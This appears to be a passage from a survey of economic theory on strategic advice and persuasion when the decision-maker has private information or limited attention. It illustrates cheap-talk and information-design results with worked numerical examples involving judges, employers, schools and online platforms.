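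If the chair has no evidence of her own, the adviser is honest. When his evidence is favourable, approval is worth 0.8 to him and rejection only 0.2 + 0.1. If she has evidence that is right 77% of the time, she approves whenever it is favourable, whatever he says, so his advice can change her decision only when her evidence is unfavourable. An adviser with favourable evidence should therefore decide whether to lie by considering only the case in which hers is unfavourable. The project is then good with probability 0.54, so approval is worth 0.54 to him and rejection 0.46 + 0.1, and he lies. She learns nothing from him, and the share of decisions she gets right falls from 80% to 77%.

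The better her evidence, the closer the conflict comes to an even bet. When the two are equally accurate it is exactly even, and any private stake, however small, tips him into lying. For an adviser who is right 80% of the time, their formula gives the accuracy at which her evidence ends his advice:

| Private stake of each side | Accuracy of her evidence above which he tells her nothing |
|---|---|
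| 0.01 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 76.6% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% |

In the top row the decision-maker loses almost nothing, because evidence good enough to silence the adviser is nearly as good as his. She loses much more in the bottom row, where her evidence is right only 58% of the time but silences an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Her evidence is also too weak to overcome her own stake in approving, so she approves everything and is right half the time.

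The adviser lies because the chair overrules him when he is probably wrong, so an insincere recommendation takes effect mostly in close cases, where it does little harm. The result also depends on her having only two actions. Ishida and Shimizu show that if she could vary her action by degrees, honest advice would survive as long as the conflict of interest was small enough.

### Advice that the slightest knowledge upsets

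In these examples the decision-maker's evidence is reasonably good. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky ask what happens when it is almost worthless. Their adviser ranks the actions the same way in every state. A policymaker thinks states 0 and 1 are equally likely. She adopts policy 0 or policy 1 if she is at least 60% sure of the matching state, and otherwise does nothing. The adviser gets 3 from policy 0, 4 from policy 1 and 1 from inaction.

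If he says nothing useful, she does nothing and he gets 1. He does better by always saying "1" when the state is 1, and saying "1" two times in three when it is 0. When he says "0", she knows it is true and adopts policy 0. When he says "1", she is exactly 60% sure of it and therefore indifferent about adopting policy 1. If she adopts it two times in three, both messages are worth 3 to him on average, so he has no reason to depart from the pattern. If she has a weak private signal, this barely changes, and he even gains slightly.

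Suppose she can also choose a drastic policy, which she adopts if she is at least 80% sure of state 0 and which is worth nothing to the adviser. If he says "0" only when it is true, she will be sure of state 0 when she hears it and adopt that policy. So he has to leave some doubt by sometimes sending each message in each state, and he will do that only if both messages are worth the same to him in both states.

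If the decision-maker has no private signal, the two messages can be equally good for the expert in both states, because her response to a message does not depend on the state. A private signal changes this. After message "1" she is on the borderline, so a signal that is right slightly more often than not makes her more likely to adopt policy 1 when the state is 1 than when it is not. The two messages can then no longer be equally good in both states. However weak her signal is, the equilibrium worth 3 no longer exists, though one worth 2 does.

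Arieli and colleagues prove that the adviser's best equilibrium withstands the decision-maker having a small amount of private information only if it tells her nothing or if the adviser sometimes sends a message that fully reveals the state. They measure the harm by the adviser's payoff, so the result concerns his influence and leaves open how well she decides. Under Bayesian persuasion, the harm to the adviser shrinks to zero as her private information does.

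### Knowledge of something the adviser does not know

Most of these models assume that the decision-maker's evidence is a less informative version of what the adviser knows, and that the adviser cares only about which action the decision-maker takes. Changing either assumption can reverse the result.

The decision-maker's knowledge may be about something other than what the expert knows. In *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission* (Chiba and Hori, 2020), each side holds a separate, independent piece of the answer. If the right action is the sum of the two pieces, her piece moves her action by the same amount whatever he says, so his incentive to exaggerate is the same as if she knew nothing. Her knowledge then improves her decision without affecting his advice.

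When the right decision depends on the product of what the decision-maker knows and what her adviser knows, her knowledge can make him completely honest. Suppose a factory manager knows whether demand is about to rise or fall, and her adviser knows by how much. He wants output to be b above the right level, and he thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. If he overstates the change by e and demand rises, output is e too high, and he misses his target by b − e. If demand falls, output is e too low, and he misses by b + e. His average squared loss is b² + e², which is smallest when e is zero.

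In general, the expert behaves as though his bias were b multiplied by the average of the decision-maker's piece of information and divided by the average of its square. Here her piece is +1 or −1 and averages zero, so his effective bias is zero. If he thought a rise 80% likely, his effective bias would be 0.6b. Telling him the direction in advance would restore the full bias b, so she does better to keep it to herself. Her information can also increase his effective bias. If her piece is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, his effective bias is 1.5b, because his information often matters little and he has to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

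Watson (1996), in *Information Transmission When the Informed Party Is Confused*, had also relied on the adviser's ignorance. In Moreno de Barreda's summary, the two sides hold complementary information, and the adviser tells the truth because he does not know which action would be best.

Advice and private inquiry can also complement each other when the advice shows a decision-maker where to look. In Ball and Gao (2025), *Checking Cheap Talk*, the state has several components, and the decision-maker can check only one before making a yes-or-no choice. The adviser tells her which components are highest, and she checks one of those. For example, a job applicant who wants the post regardless of how well he fits it might name his strongest skills, knowing that the employer will test one.

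### When uncertainty about her reaction keeps him honest

The risk effect can dominate if the adviser fears large misses enough. Moreno de Barreda gives an example in which his loss rises with the sixth power, rather than the square, of the distance between the decision and the one he prefers. With a bias of 0.25, he would tell an uninformed decision-maker nothing, but if she has a normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 0.5, he becomes willing to report whether the state is below 0.012. That report conveys very little information. Moreno de Barreda also suspects that the effect disappears if the decision-maker is as risk-averse as the adviser, because the decision-maker would then react so cautiously to her signal that he would have little to fear.

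In Seidmann's *Effective Cheap Talk with Conflicting Interests* (1990), the decision-maker's private knowledge makes honest advice possible rather than silencing it. Moreno de Barreda explains that Seidmann's advisers all rank the possible actions the same way but differ in which gambles they would accept. Suppose job applicants all want as much pay as possible, and only the employer knows whether a new branch will open. Applicants who claim to be specialists get high pay if it opens and low pay if it does not, while those who claim to be generalists get middling pay either way. Bold applicants claim to be specialists and cautious ones claim to be generalists, so the employer learns which kind she is dealing with. If everybody knew whether the branch would open, every applicant would make whichever claim paid better, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

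How the decision-maker's evidence can be wrong also matters. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, consider a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and she cannot tell which. If the two are equally likely and the bias is again 0.1, then at the cut-off of 0.3 the adviser wants a decision of 0.4, midway between the 0.15 he gets by saying "low" and the 0.65 he gets by saying "high".

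Suppose her signal reads 0.3. If he says "low", the two sources agree, so she trusts her signal more and chooses about 0.27, which is closer to what he wants. If he says "high", they disagree, so she dismisses her signal as noise and still chooses 0.65. Her signal therefore makes honesty more attractive to him without making the lie more attractive, and the cut-off can move up. They prove that every set of reports the adviser could credibly make to an ignorant decision-maker remains credible, and that more informative ones become possible. The adviser can convey some information even at a bias of 0.25.

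When her survey conflicted with the engineer's advice, the mayor compromised between the two, because a survey that is wrong is usually off by one step. A decision-maker whose source is either excellent or useless will instead disregard it when the adviser contradicts it, so the adviser's exaggeration has its full effect and pushes the decision too far.

### An adviser who wants to seem honest

The remaining assumption is that the adviser cares only about the decision. In Olszewski (2004), *Informal communication*, he also wants the decision-maker to think him honest, and if he wants this strongly enough, telling the truth is the only equilibrium. This result depends on her private information, which she can use to check his statements. If her evidence is right 70% of the time, it will agree with a true statement 70% of the time and with a false one 30% of the time. An adviser who cannot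 see her evidence therefore protects his reputation best by telling the truth. Without evidence of her own, she could not check his statements, and other equilibria would be possible.

Olszewski adds that a decision-maker may have to ask an expert about things that are irrelevant to her decision. A homeowner who knows something about wiring but nothing about roofs could question a builder on both. His answers about the wiring help her judge how far to trust him about the roof.

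The mayor's private information protects her here for much the same reason that it hurt her before. Because her evidence tends to point to the truth, lying is less risky for the engineer, who cares only about what she spends, but riskier for an adviser who cares what she thinks of him. The protection weakens if the adviser can guess what she believes, since agreeing with her may then make him look more honest than telling the truth would. Moreno de Barreda mentions earlier work in which advisers who worry about their reputation pander in this way.

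In Horner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge must tell a real expert from a quack. The expert tells the truth, while the quack imitates him and sometimes panders to what the judge already thinks. The better a judge's own evidence, the better her chances of telling the two apart and getting at the truth, so hearing competing sources may widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed audiences.

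## The view that a persuader designs around what the decision-maker knows

The mayor's survey ended her engineer's honest advice because he could only talk, and exaggerating became safer once her own evidence would partly correct it. An adviser who commits to a disclosure rule can respond differently. Even without seeing her evidence, if he knows how reliable it is, he can work out how she will react to anything he might reveal and choose his rule accordingly. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin 2018) gives an example in which a slight improvement in the decision-maker's evidence leads the adviser to choose a rule that eliminates everything she had been gaining.

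### A school, an employer and an interview

A school chooses what its transcripts reveal and wants employers to hire as many of its students as possible. One student in five is good. An employer gains 1 from hiring a good student and loses 1 from hiring a bad one, so she hires anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. She sees the transcript and then holds an interview, which costs her nothing and correctly shows whether the student is good with probability p, for good and bad students alike. The school knows p but never learns the result of an interview.

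If p is 0.5, the interview gives the employer no information, and the school can do what the prosecutor did. Of every 100 students, it gives the good grade to the 20 good ones and 20 of the bad ones, and the employer hires all 40.

When the interview is informative, the school has to decide whether to convince an employer who has just held a bad interview or one who has just held a good one. If a grade's holders are good with probability p, a bad interview lowers the employer's belief that the student is good to exactly 0.5, and she still hires. After a good interview, a grade whose holders are good with probability 1 − p is enough. Kolotilin labels these grades A and B, and adds a grade C that only bad students receive.

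The school has only 20 good students per 100 to spread over its grades. Each A uses up p of a good student and always leads to a job. Each B uses up only 1 − p, but it leads to a job only if the interview goes well, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Per good student used, an A therefore yields 1/p jobs and a B yields 2p. B is the better bargain when 2p is greater than 1/p, that is, when p is above 1/√2, or about 0.707. This gives three grading policies:

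- Below 0.707, the school uses A and C. A share 0.2/p of students get an A, and the employer hires all of them.
- Between 0.707 and 0.8, it uses B and C. A share 0.2/(1 − p) get a B, and the employer hires those who interview well, which comes to 0.4p of all students.
- Above 0.8, it uses A and B. Giving everybody a B would no longer use up all the good students, because 1 − p is now below 0.2, so the school gives a few students an A instead.

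The table shows what each side gets per student. Its last column, based on the same assumptions, shows what the employer would get from her interviews if the school issued no transcripts.

| Accuracy of the interview, p | Grades in use | School: share of students hired | Employer's payoff | Employer's payoff from interviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A and C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | A and C | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0 |
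| Just below 0.707 | A and C | 0.28 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Just above 0.707 | B and C | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | B and C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | B and C | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A and B | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

### Why a better interview can leave the employer with nothing

When the interview's accuracy reaches 0.707, the school stops trying to convince the employer to hire after a bad interview. Just below that point, 28 students in 100 have the good grade, 20 of them really are good, and she hires all 28. Just above it, 68 have the good grade. She turns away more than half after interviewing them and still hires 28, but only 14 of these are good, so her gains from good hires exactly offset her losses from bad ones. The prosecutor used weak cases in the same way when the judge could buy a cheap test of fixed accuracy.

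The employer's gains below 0.707 come from interviews that go well. The school has to set the standard for an A high enough to satisfy her after a discouraging interview, so after an encouraging one she is more than satisfied and gains the difference. When the school instead sets the standard to suit her after an encouraging interview, she is only just willing to hire. She does not hire after a discouraging one, so she gains nothing in either case.

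The last column shows how little of this comes from using the interview directly. On its own, an interview that is right 70% of the time could never persuade her to hire from a pool in which one student in five is good. It is still worth 0.114 to her because it leads the school to grade more strictly. Above an accuracy of 0.707, the school's grading removes this entire gain, and she gets only what her interviews would bring her without transcripts, which is nothing until they are right more than 80% of the time.

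If the school could read her interview notes before grading, it would raise her belief to exactly 0.5 whenever she was not already willing to hire, and at 0.7 her payoff would be zero instead of 0.114. Kolotilin proves a related general result about information that depends only on the state, so that an adviser who knows the state also knows what she has learned. More of this information never hurts the decision-maker or helps the adviser. The reversals occur only when her evidence is private and of middling quality.

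Cases in which a more informative private source hurts the decision-maker also seem to be common. Kolotilin shows that whenever the state can take only two values and the adviser is keener to act than an uninformed decision-maker, there are two private sources of which the more informative one leaves the decision-maker worse off and the adviser better off. The better source may have to err more often in one direction than the other. Kolotilin mentions an example by Bergemann and Morris in which the adviser's payoff falls steadily as the source becomes more accurate, as long as it is equally reliable in both states.

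Kolotilin proves that a decision-maker with any private source still does at least as well in this setting as one with none. A committed adviser gives an uninformed decision-maker nothing of value, so she has nothing to lose by acquiring a source. The mayor, by contrast, lost advice that was worth more than her survey. An employer can lose only by improving on a source she already has. Kolotilin suggests that the poor reliability of job interviews, documented in earlier research, may help employers by pushing schools towards more informative transcripts.

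The school keeps much of its influence. Unless the interview is right more than 90% of the time, the school places at least 28 students in 100, compared with 20 if its transcripts were fully honest.

### Which cases the adviser leaves to her own judgement

A student in Kolotilin's example is either good or bad. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) allows quality to vary continuously, so an adviser has to decide which cases to push and which to leave to the decision-maker.

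In one example, an online platform wants a customer to buy a product. The product's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she gains the quality minus 0.75 if she buys. If she has no information of her own about the quality, the platform does best by revealing only whether it is above 0.5. The average quality above that line is exactly 0.75, so she buys half the time and gains nothing on average.

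Now suppose she has also formed an impression of the product. The impression is favourable with a probability equal to the quality itself, so a product of quality 0.9 makes a good impression nine times in ten. The platform's best rule sorts products into three groups. Solving their equations gives these approximate boundaries:

| Quality | What the platform reveals | Who buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 to 0.88 | A solid product | Everyone |
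| 0.45 to 0.66, and 0.88 to 1 | Could be good or bad | Only those with a favourable impression |
| Below 0.45 | Not worth buying | Nobody |

The customer with a poor impression buys if the product's quality falls in the narrow middle range, and the one with a favourable impression buys if it falls in a wider range that contains the narrow one. Guo and Shmaya call this structure nested intervals and prove that it is optimal however many different impressions the customer might have, as long as better products tend to make better impressions.

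The platform leaves its very best products out of the group it recommends to everyone because the two customers disagree about how likely such products are. A customer with a poor impression thinks a quality of 0.95 very unlikely, so leaving these products out does little to make the recommendation less credible to her. A customer with a favourable impression thinks it quite likely, and the possibility persuades her to take a chance on the vague group. The platform can then fill the rest of that group with mediocre products, which the doubtful customer thinks likely and which would put her off most if it recommended them.

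In the vague group, the customer decides for herself but does not gain from doing so, because the platform mixes its products so that a customer with a favourable impression only just breaks even. Overall, customers buy about 45% of the time. If the platform had to convince both kinds of customer every time, they would buy 37.5% of the time, and the customer's average gain would be 0.023 instead of 0.004. Here too, the platform stops trying to convince the doubtful customer in some cases once her impressions are accurate enough. By the paper's formula, this happens when the chance of a favourable impression ranges from about a quarter for the worst product to about three-quarters for the best.

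Guo and Shmaya connect this to patterns that others had noticed in advertising and medicine. Mayzlin and Shin argued in 2011 that advertisements for the best and the worst products tend to contain no specific facts, while those for middling products do. They reasoned that a vague advertisement invites people to research the product themselves, which favours a good product. Bradford, Turner and Williams studied the prescribing of drugs for conditions the regulator has not approved them for, which rose from 29.9% to 38.3% of use between 1993 and 2008. A company cannot market a drug for such a use, so sales depend on what doctors already know, and they observed that the drug may be the best option or a poorer one. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since other explanations would predict much the same.

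### Asking the decision-maker what she knows

An adviser who cannot see the decision-maker's private information might ask for it and offer different disclosures depending on the answer. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) show in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, in a broad class of cases, asking does not help the adviser.

In this model, the decision-maker either acts or does not. If she acts, her payoff is the state minus a private threshold, which is unrelated to the state. So her private information is how much persuading she needs, while the adviser knows only how thresholds are spread across people. He can publish one report for everyone, or ask for her threshold and choose a report to match, in which case she can lie to get a better report.

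Suppose the adviser offers a choice of two reports, one revealing whether the state is above 0.4 and the other whether it is above 0.6. A decision-maker who chooses the first and follows it will act when the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, while one who chooses the second will not. Choosing the first therefore means that she prefers, on average, to act when the state lies in that band. If the adviser published both reports, she would learn that the state was in the band and would still act, and those who chose the second would still not act. A single public report therefore achieves everything the menu does. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that this holds for every menu in their setting and for any payoff to the adviser that combines the decision-maker's action with her welfare.

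In their model, private knowledge is a matter of taste, but Guo and Shmaya reach a similar conclusion for knowledge that is evidence about the state, like the customer's impression. In Guo and Shmaya's setting, a public rule cannot reproduce every scheme that tailors disclosure to the answer, but it can reproduce the adviser's best one. An adviser facing a yes-or-no decision therefore does just as well if people refuse to tell him what they know, provided he knows how that knowledge is distributed.

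#### When there are more than two actions

The conclusion fails once the decision-maker has a third option. *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) explains how, and the following example meets its conditions. A salesman cares only about getting clients to make a large investment, but they can also make a small one or none. The return is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Cautious clients, the great majority, make a small investment if they expect a return of at least 0.4 and a large one if they expect at least 0.75. Bold clients need only 0.3 and 0.6.

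If the salesman gives every client the same report, he does best by revealing only whether the return is above 0.5. It is above 0.5 half the time, and because it then averages 0.75, all clients make the large investment. When the return is below 0.5, nobody invests.

He can do better by offering bold clients their own report. It recommends the large investment whenever the return is above 0.46, and it identifies returns between 0.3 and 0.4, where a small investment suits them. Bold clients gain slightly more from the information about small investments than they lose from the inflated recommendation. They now make the large investment 54% of the time, and cautious clients have no reason to switch. He could not publish both reports, because a bold client who learned that the return was between 0.46 and 0.5 would choose the small investment.

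With only two actions, the adviser has no second decision on which to offer help in exchange for a distortion in the first. That exchange could matter a great deal in other cases. Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, find that an adviser who gives everyone the same information may get as little as 1/n of his best payoff, where n is the number of kinds of decision-maker. Tailoring information to each kind never helps him when there are two states and two actions, but Kolotilin and colleagues find that it can help with two actions and three or more states if the decision-maker's payoff is not linear in the state.

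#### Choosing which sources people may use

A persuader may also control which sources reach people. Kolotilin and colleagues apply their result to a government that can shut down news outlets. Each outlet criticises the government when conditions fall below its own standard, so the strictest outlets criticise most often. If citizens' political positions follow a bell curve, or another distribution in a broad class, the government does best by closing every outlet stricter than some limit and leaving the rest alone. More complicated manipulation, such as restricting each citizen to one outlet, would not help the government further.

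The government closes fewer outlets when the public is harder to persuade. This complicates a 2011 study by Enikolopov and colleagues, which reported that in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, access to NTV, the country's only independent national television channel at the time, substantially reduced the government party's vote. The study treated access as unrelated to political support. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that if the government had controlled access, it would have allowed the channel in regions that already opposed it, so low support could have led to access rather than resulted from it.

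### Learning what she knows by watching what she does

In all these models the adviser knows how good the decision-maker's information is, and the school's policy depends heavily on that knowledge. Suppose the interview is right 75% of the time but the school believes it is right 70% of the time. The school issues A grades whose holders are good with probability 0.7, which is too low to convince an employer after a bad interview. She hires 17 students in 100 instead of the 30 the school could have placed, and her payoff is 0.129 instead of zero. If the school instead believes the figure is 75% when it is 70%, its B grades are too weak to convince her even after a good interview, and nobody gets a job.

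An adviser who repeatedly deals with the same kind of decision-maker may be able to correct such mistakes. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a platform whose customers all consult a review site before deciding whether to buy. The platform knows each product's quality and sees whether each customer buys, but it never sees the reviews or how customers use them.

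The school could use their method to find out how reliable the interviews are. It would try out grades with different shares of good students and watch whom the employer hires. If the interview is right 75% of the time, she hires nobody while that share is below 25%. Between 25% and 75% she hires three-quarters of the good students and one-quarter of the bad ones, and above 75% she hires everyone. The school can find the two points where her behaviour changes by repeatedly halving the range in which each must lie. The proportions she hires between those points give the interview's accuracy directly. Vurankaya and Topcu extend this to sources with many possible results and to any number of states. The adviser then uses his estimates to choose a rule that keeps a safety margin around each point where the decision-maker's behaviour changes, because a small error there can do as much harm as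 it did to the school.

They measure success by regret, the total payoff the adviser loses compared with one who knew the decision-maker's source of information from the start. With their method, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though halving the guaranteed limit on that loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. They do not know whether another method could reduce the loss faster.

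The result assumes that the source never changes, that the decision-maker has two actions, and that the adviser already knows her payoffs, her prior and how many different results the source can give. The time needed to compute the final rule also grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If she replaced her source, the adviser would have to start again. The customers in this model do not try to mislead him, although the employer in the example would gain if the school underestimated her interviews.

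*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers a decision-maker who may try to mislead her adviser. The adviser does not know her prior, and she has no other source of information. In one example, a platform charges a business for each request its language model handles, and always wants the business to proceed, whether or not the answer will be good. The business might stop some requests early to make the platform think it is more sceptical than it is. To guard against this, the platform records the business's response to a particular message and waits many rounds before acting on it. Because the business cares less about the distant future than about the present, it gains from misleading the platform only when it gives up very little now, and then its response misleads the platform only slightly. Regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of T, the number of rounds,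 so going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 cuts the guaranteed average loss by about 80%, compared with about 44% for an adviser learning about a hidden source. The defence depends on the decision-maker being less patient than the platform.

Advisers can learn about other traits in the same way. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) considers a decision-maker who moves only part of the way from her prior to the belief the evidence justifies. The adviser can learn how far she moves just by watching her actions, and his total loss barely grows however long they interact. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), the adviser learns without repeated interaction. Before he commits to a rule and meets the decision-maker, he puts a limited number of questions to a simulation of her, which might come from customer surveys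 or an AI model.

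## The view that limited attention is the real constraint

The judge, the employer and the customer could all take in the adviser's evidence without effort, though looking elsewhere might take effort or money. Many officials, however, already have all the information they might want but lack the time to read it. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this view, a decision-maker's independent sources protect her only as far as she has time to use them, and much of an adviser's influence comes from deciding what she spends that time on.

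Economists usually study this with models in which the decision-maker can learn only from what the adviser supplies, and learning from it takes effort.

### Why every item has to repay the reading

Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to the judge, and the effort of reading the prosecutor's file on a case takes away 0.1. With his evidence in the original example, she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether or not she reads it, so now she doesn't read the file and acquits everybody. To get her to read it, he has to provide evidence that adds 10 right verdicts per 100 cases. He therefore reports "guilty" for only 50 defendants in 100, 30 of them guilty and 20 innocent. She then gets 80 verdicts right, which is just enough to make up for the effort. As the effort of reading rises, his reports have to be more accurate, and at 0.3 he has to reveal everything. Above 0.3, she reads nothing.

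Decision-makers can also skim. Models of rational inattention let the decision-maker take in all of what the adviser supplies or any less precise version of it, and assume that this takes more effort the further it moves her beliefs. An adviser who knows what she will skip can leave it out without changing her decision. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, therefore need to consider only disclosures that she would willingly read in full. In their model, she will do so if telling each message apart from the next is worth the effort.

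### A well-meaning adviser who leaves things out

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that an adviser may withhold information about one issue so that the decision-maker pays attention to another, even when the two agree on what makes a decision good. Their adviser cares how good her decision is but not how much effort it takes her. Giving her everything and letting her choose what to read is always best only when there is a single issue, meaning that the state can take just two values.

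Suppose a minister has to protect a town below a dam, and her briefing contains a one-page note on the river and a long engineering report on the dam. Reading the note prevents 6 units of damage and takes her 1 unit of effort. Reading the report prevents 10 and takes 8. Reading both prevents only 13, because some of the precautions overlap. Her net gain after subtracting effort is 5 from the note, 2 from the report, and 4 from both, so she reads only the note. If her aide removes it, she reads the report. The town is then better protected, but the minister is worse off because her net gain falls from 5 to 2.

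The example assumes that she reads each document completely or not at all. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues she can skim. With only one issue, she could learn everything in the short note by skimming the long report, so leaving material out would only reduce what she learned.

The aide's trick also works only because the minister can stop reading when she likes. If she had set aside exactly 8 units of effort and had no other use for them, she would have chosen the report without his help. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, state more generally that full disclosure is always best when interests agree and the reader has a fixed capacity for attention. Withholding can help only when the amount of attention she gives depends on what she receives.

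### From downplaying to exaggerating

The 2022 paper works out the best disclosure in an example with three states. A teacher is preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1, and the right answer is −1 for a false statement, 0 for an uncertain one and 1 for a true one. She loses the square of the distance between her answer and the right one. The teacher wants her to score well and does not count her effort. The figures below assume that the three kinds of statement are equally common.

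Her cost of attention is κ times the sum of the squared changes in her three probabilities. Telling two messages apart is worth it if the squared difference between her answers is at least κ times the sum of the squared differences between the beliefs behind those answers. For a statement she knows to be true and one she knows to be uncertain, her answers differ by 1 and the squared differences between her beliefs sum to 2, so she will learn to tell them apart only if κ is 0.5 or less.

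Suppose κ is 0.8 and the teacher gives the student all the information. She works out which way each statement leans but doesn't bother to find out which ones are uncertain. Her answers are all 2/3 or −2/3, and her average loss is 0.22. The teacher can reduce this loss to 0.14 by presenting 21% of the true statements and 21% of the false ones as uncertain. The student still answers 0 when she hears "uncertain", so her answers to "true" and "uncertain" still differ by 1. But her beliefs after hearing them are closer together, because some of the "uncertain" statements are true. The sum of the squared differences between those beliefs falls from 2 to 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 is 1, so she is just willing to learn the difference.

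| Attention cost, κ | Teacher's best lesson | Student's loss with it | Student's loss if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Reveals everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Presents 21% of true and false statements as uncertain | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Presents every uncertain statement as true | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1.75 | Presents 83% of uncertain statements as true and 17% as false | 0.20 | 0.22 |
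| Above 2 | Reveals nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best lesson changes abruptly when the cost of attention reaches about 0.86. Just below that, the teacher downplays, calling a quarter of the true and false statements uncertain. Just above it, he exaggerates, presenting every uncertain statement as true. When true, false and uncertain statements are equally common, presenting every uncertain statement as false would work just as well. Downplaying makes one answer in six wrong by a full point, while exaggerating makes two in three wrong by half a point, and the two do equal damage at the cost where the best lesson changes.

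The student is worse off with the teacher's lesson once her effort is counted. At κ = 0.8, her loss plus her effort is 0.50 with the lesson and 0.40 if she gets all the material. She would always prefer to have all the material, since she can ignore what she does not want. The teacher improves her answers by taking that choice away, so the result depends on his not counting her effort.

### Exaggeration between people who agree

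The teacher commits to his lesson in advance, but an adviser who can't commit has a reason to exaggerate even if he has no bias. Suppose an aide and his boss agree about which projects deserve approval, but only she has to make the effort to read his memos carefully enough to avoid mistakes. She takes more care when more seems to be at stake. An aide with a mildly good project wants her to take as much care as possible, so he describes it as excellent. She learns to expect this, and "excellent" comes to mean only that the project is better than doing nothing.

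Bloedel and Segal find that in these circumstances the adviser can convey at most the sign of the state, which tells the decision-maker whether to act. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an unbiased adviser could tell her everything. The results differ because Bloedel and Segal's adviser agrees with the decision-maker about the decision but not about how much attention it deserves.

Suppose an adviser can commit in advance to what he will disclose, and his interests match the decision-maker's. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that he should give a flat recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full detail in the cases between. She then pays closer attention to cases with middling stakes, and her decisions improve overall. An online retailer who cares only about revenue instead provides detail that distracts the customer, so she sometimes buys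 a poor product by mistake.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, add that the misaligned adviser may use this kind of detail for states in which he and the reader want different actions. Their reader spends attention to find out what the adviser's message says, whereas the student spends it to learn about the state. If a message contains irrelevant variation, their reader has to work through that too.

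### A persuader who first has to be read

Making information harder to process can protect a decision-maker from a persuader, up to a point. Wei (2021), in *Persuasion under costly learning*, studies an adviser who wants one particular action from a rationally inattentive reader. With two states, the adviser's best disclosure has only two messages, which the reader reads in full.

The table shows the courtroom case in this model. The judge's cost of attention is k times the reduction in entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to calculate the cost of her inquiries. Here the cost comes from absorbing the prosecutor's evidence, which is her only source of information.

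| Cost of attention, k | Probability of guilt after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 | Right verdicts less cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 50 | 76 | 74.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 41 | 79 | 75.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 28 | 80 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7 | 73 | 70.2 |
| 1.2 or more | none | 0 | 70 | 70 |

A small attention cost k makes the judge better off, because the prosecutor has to send better evidence to get her to read it. Her payoff is highest when k is near 0.2. Above that, it falls because the better evidence doesn't make up for how much less she absorbs, and once k passes about 1.18 she stops reading. The prosecutor's payoff falls as k rises over this whole range. A higher cost of outside information only weakened her threat to check, whereas a cost of reading what he sends gives her a reason to ignore him.

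A judge who can skim the file keeps some of the gain, unlike the judge who had to read all of it or none. She stops when the next detail is not worth reading, so the earlier details are worth more to her than the effort of reading them.

An adviser rarely knows how busy or how sceptical his reader is. In *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025), the reader privately knows her cost of attention and how good the state has to be for her to act, and she chooses how likely she is to see the adviser's message. Suppose a product's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a platform reveals the exact quality if it is below 0.6 but otherwise says only that the product is good. If reading costs 0.05, only customers whose minimum expected quality for buying is between 0.32 and 0.68 will read. Customers with lower standards buy without reading, and those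 with higher standards neither read nor buy.

Dall'Ara finds that a rule that reveals bad states and lumps together the good ones is best for the adviser if the distribution of people's standards has a single peak. He also finds that the adviser reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. The adviser gains nothing by asking each reader about her standards and matching the report to them, which extends Kolotilin and colleagues' result about yes-or-no decisions to inattentive readers.

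### Keeping her listening

Evidence often arrives over time, and the decision-maker can stop listening at any moment. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) study a salesperson and a buyer who both bear a cost for every moment the pitch lasts. Neither can commit in advance to what they will do.

The pitch can fail completely, however small the cost. If the buyer expects little information from the salesperson, he decides at once. Because she knows he is about to leave, she tries for a single quick breakthrough with as little information as possible, so his expectation is correct. If he instead expects her to be informative, he keeps waiting when she pauses, so she gains nothing by holding back and continues. As the cost approaches zero, these expectations can support any outcome from the one the prosecutor achieved to full revelation. How much a listener learns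 therefore depends on both what he expects to learn and the adviser's interests.

The best pitch depends on how close the buyer is to being convinced. If he is nearly there, the salesperson raises a possible drawback that will not apply to most buyers and rules it out, which makes him slightly more confident. If he is doubtful, she may present a feature that few people need. This will probably lower his confidence, but it could convince him immediately. If he is somewhere in between, she may combine the two approaches so that his belief stays the same until he learns something decisive.

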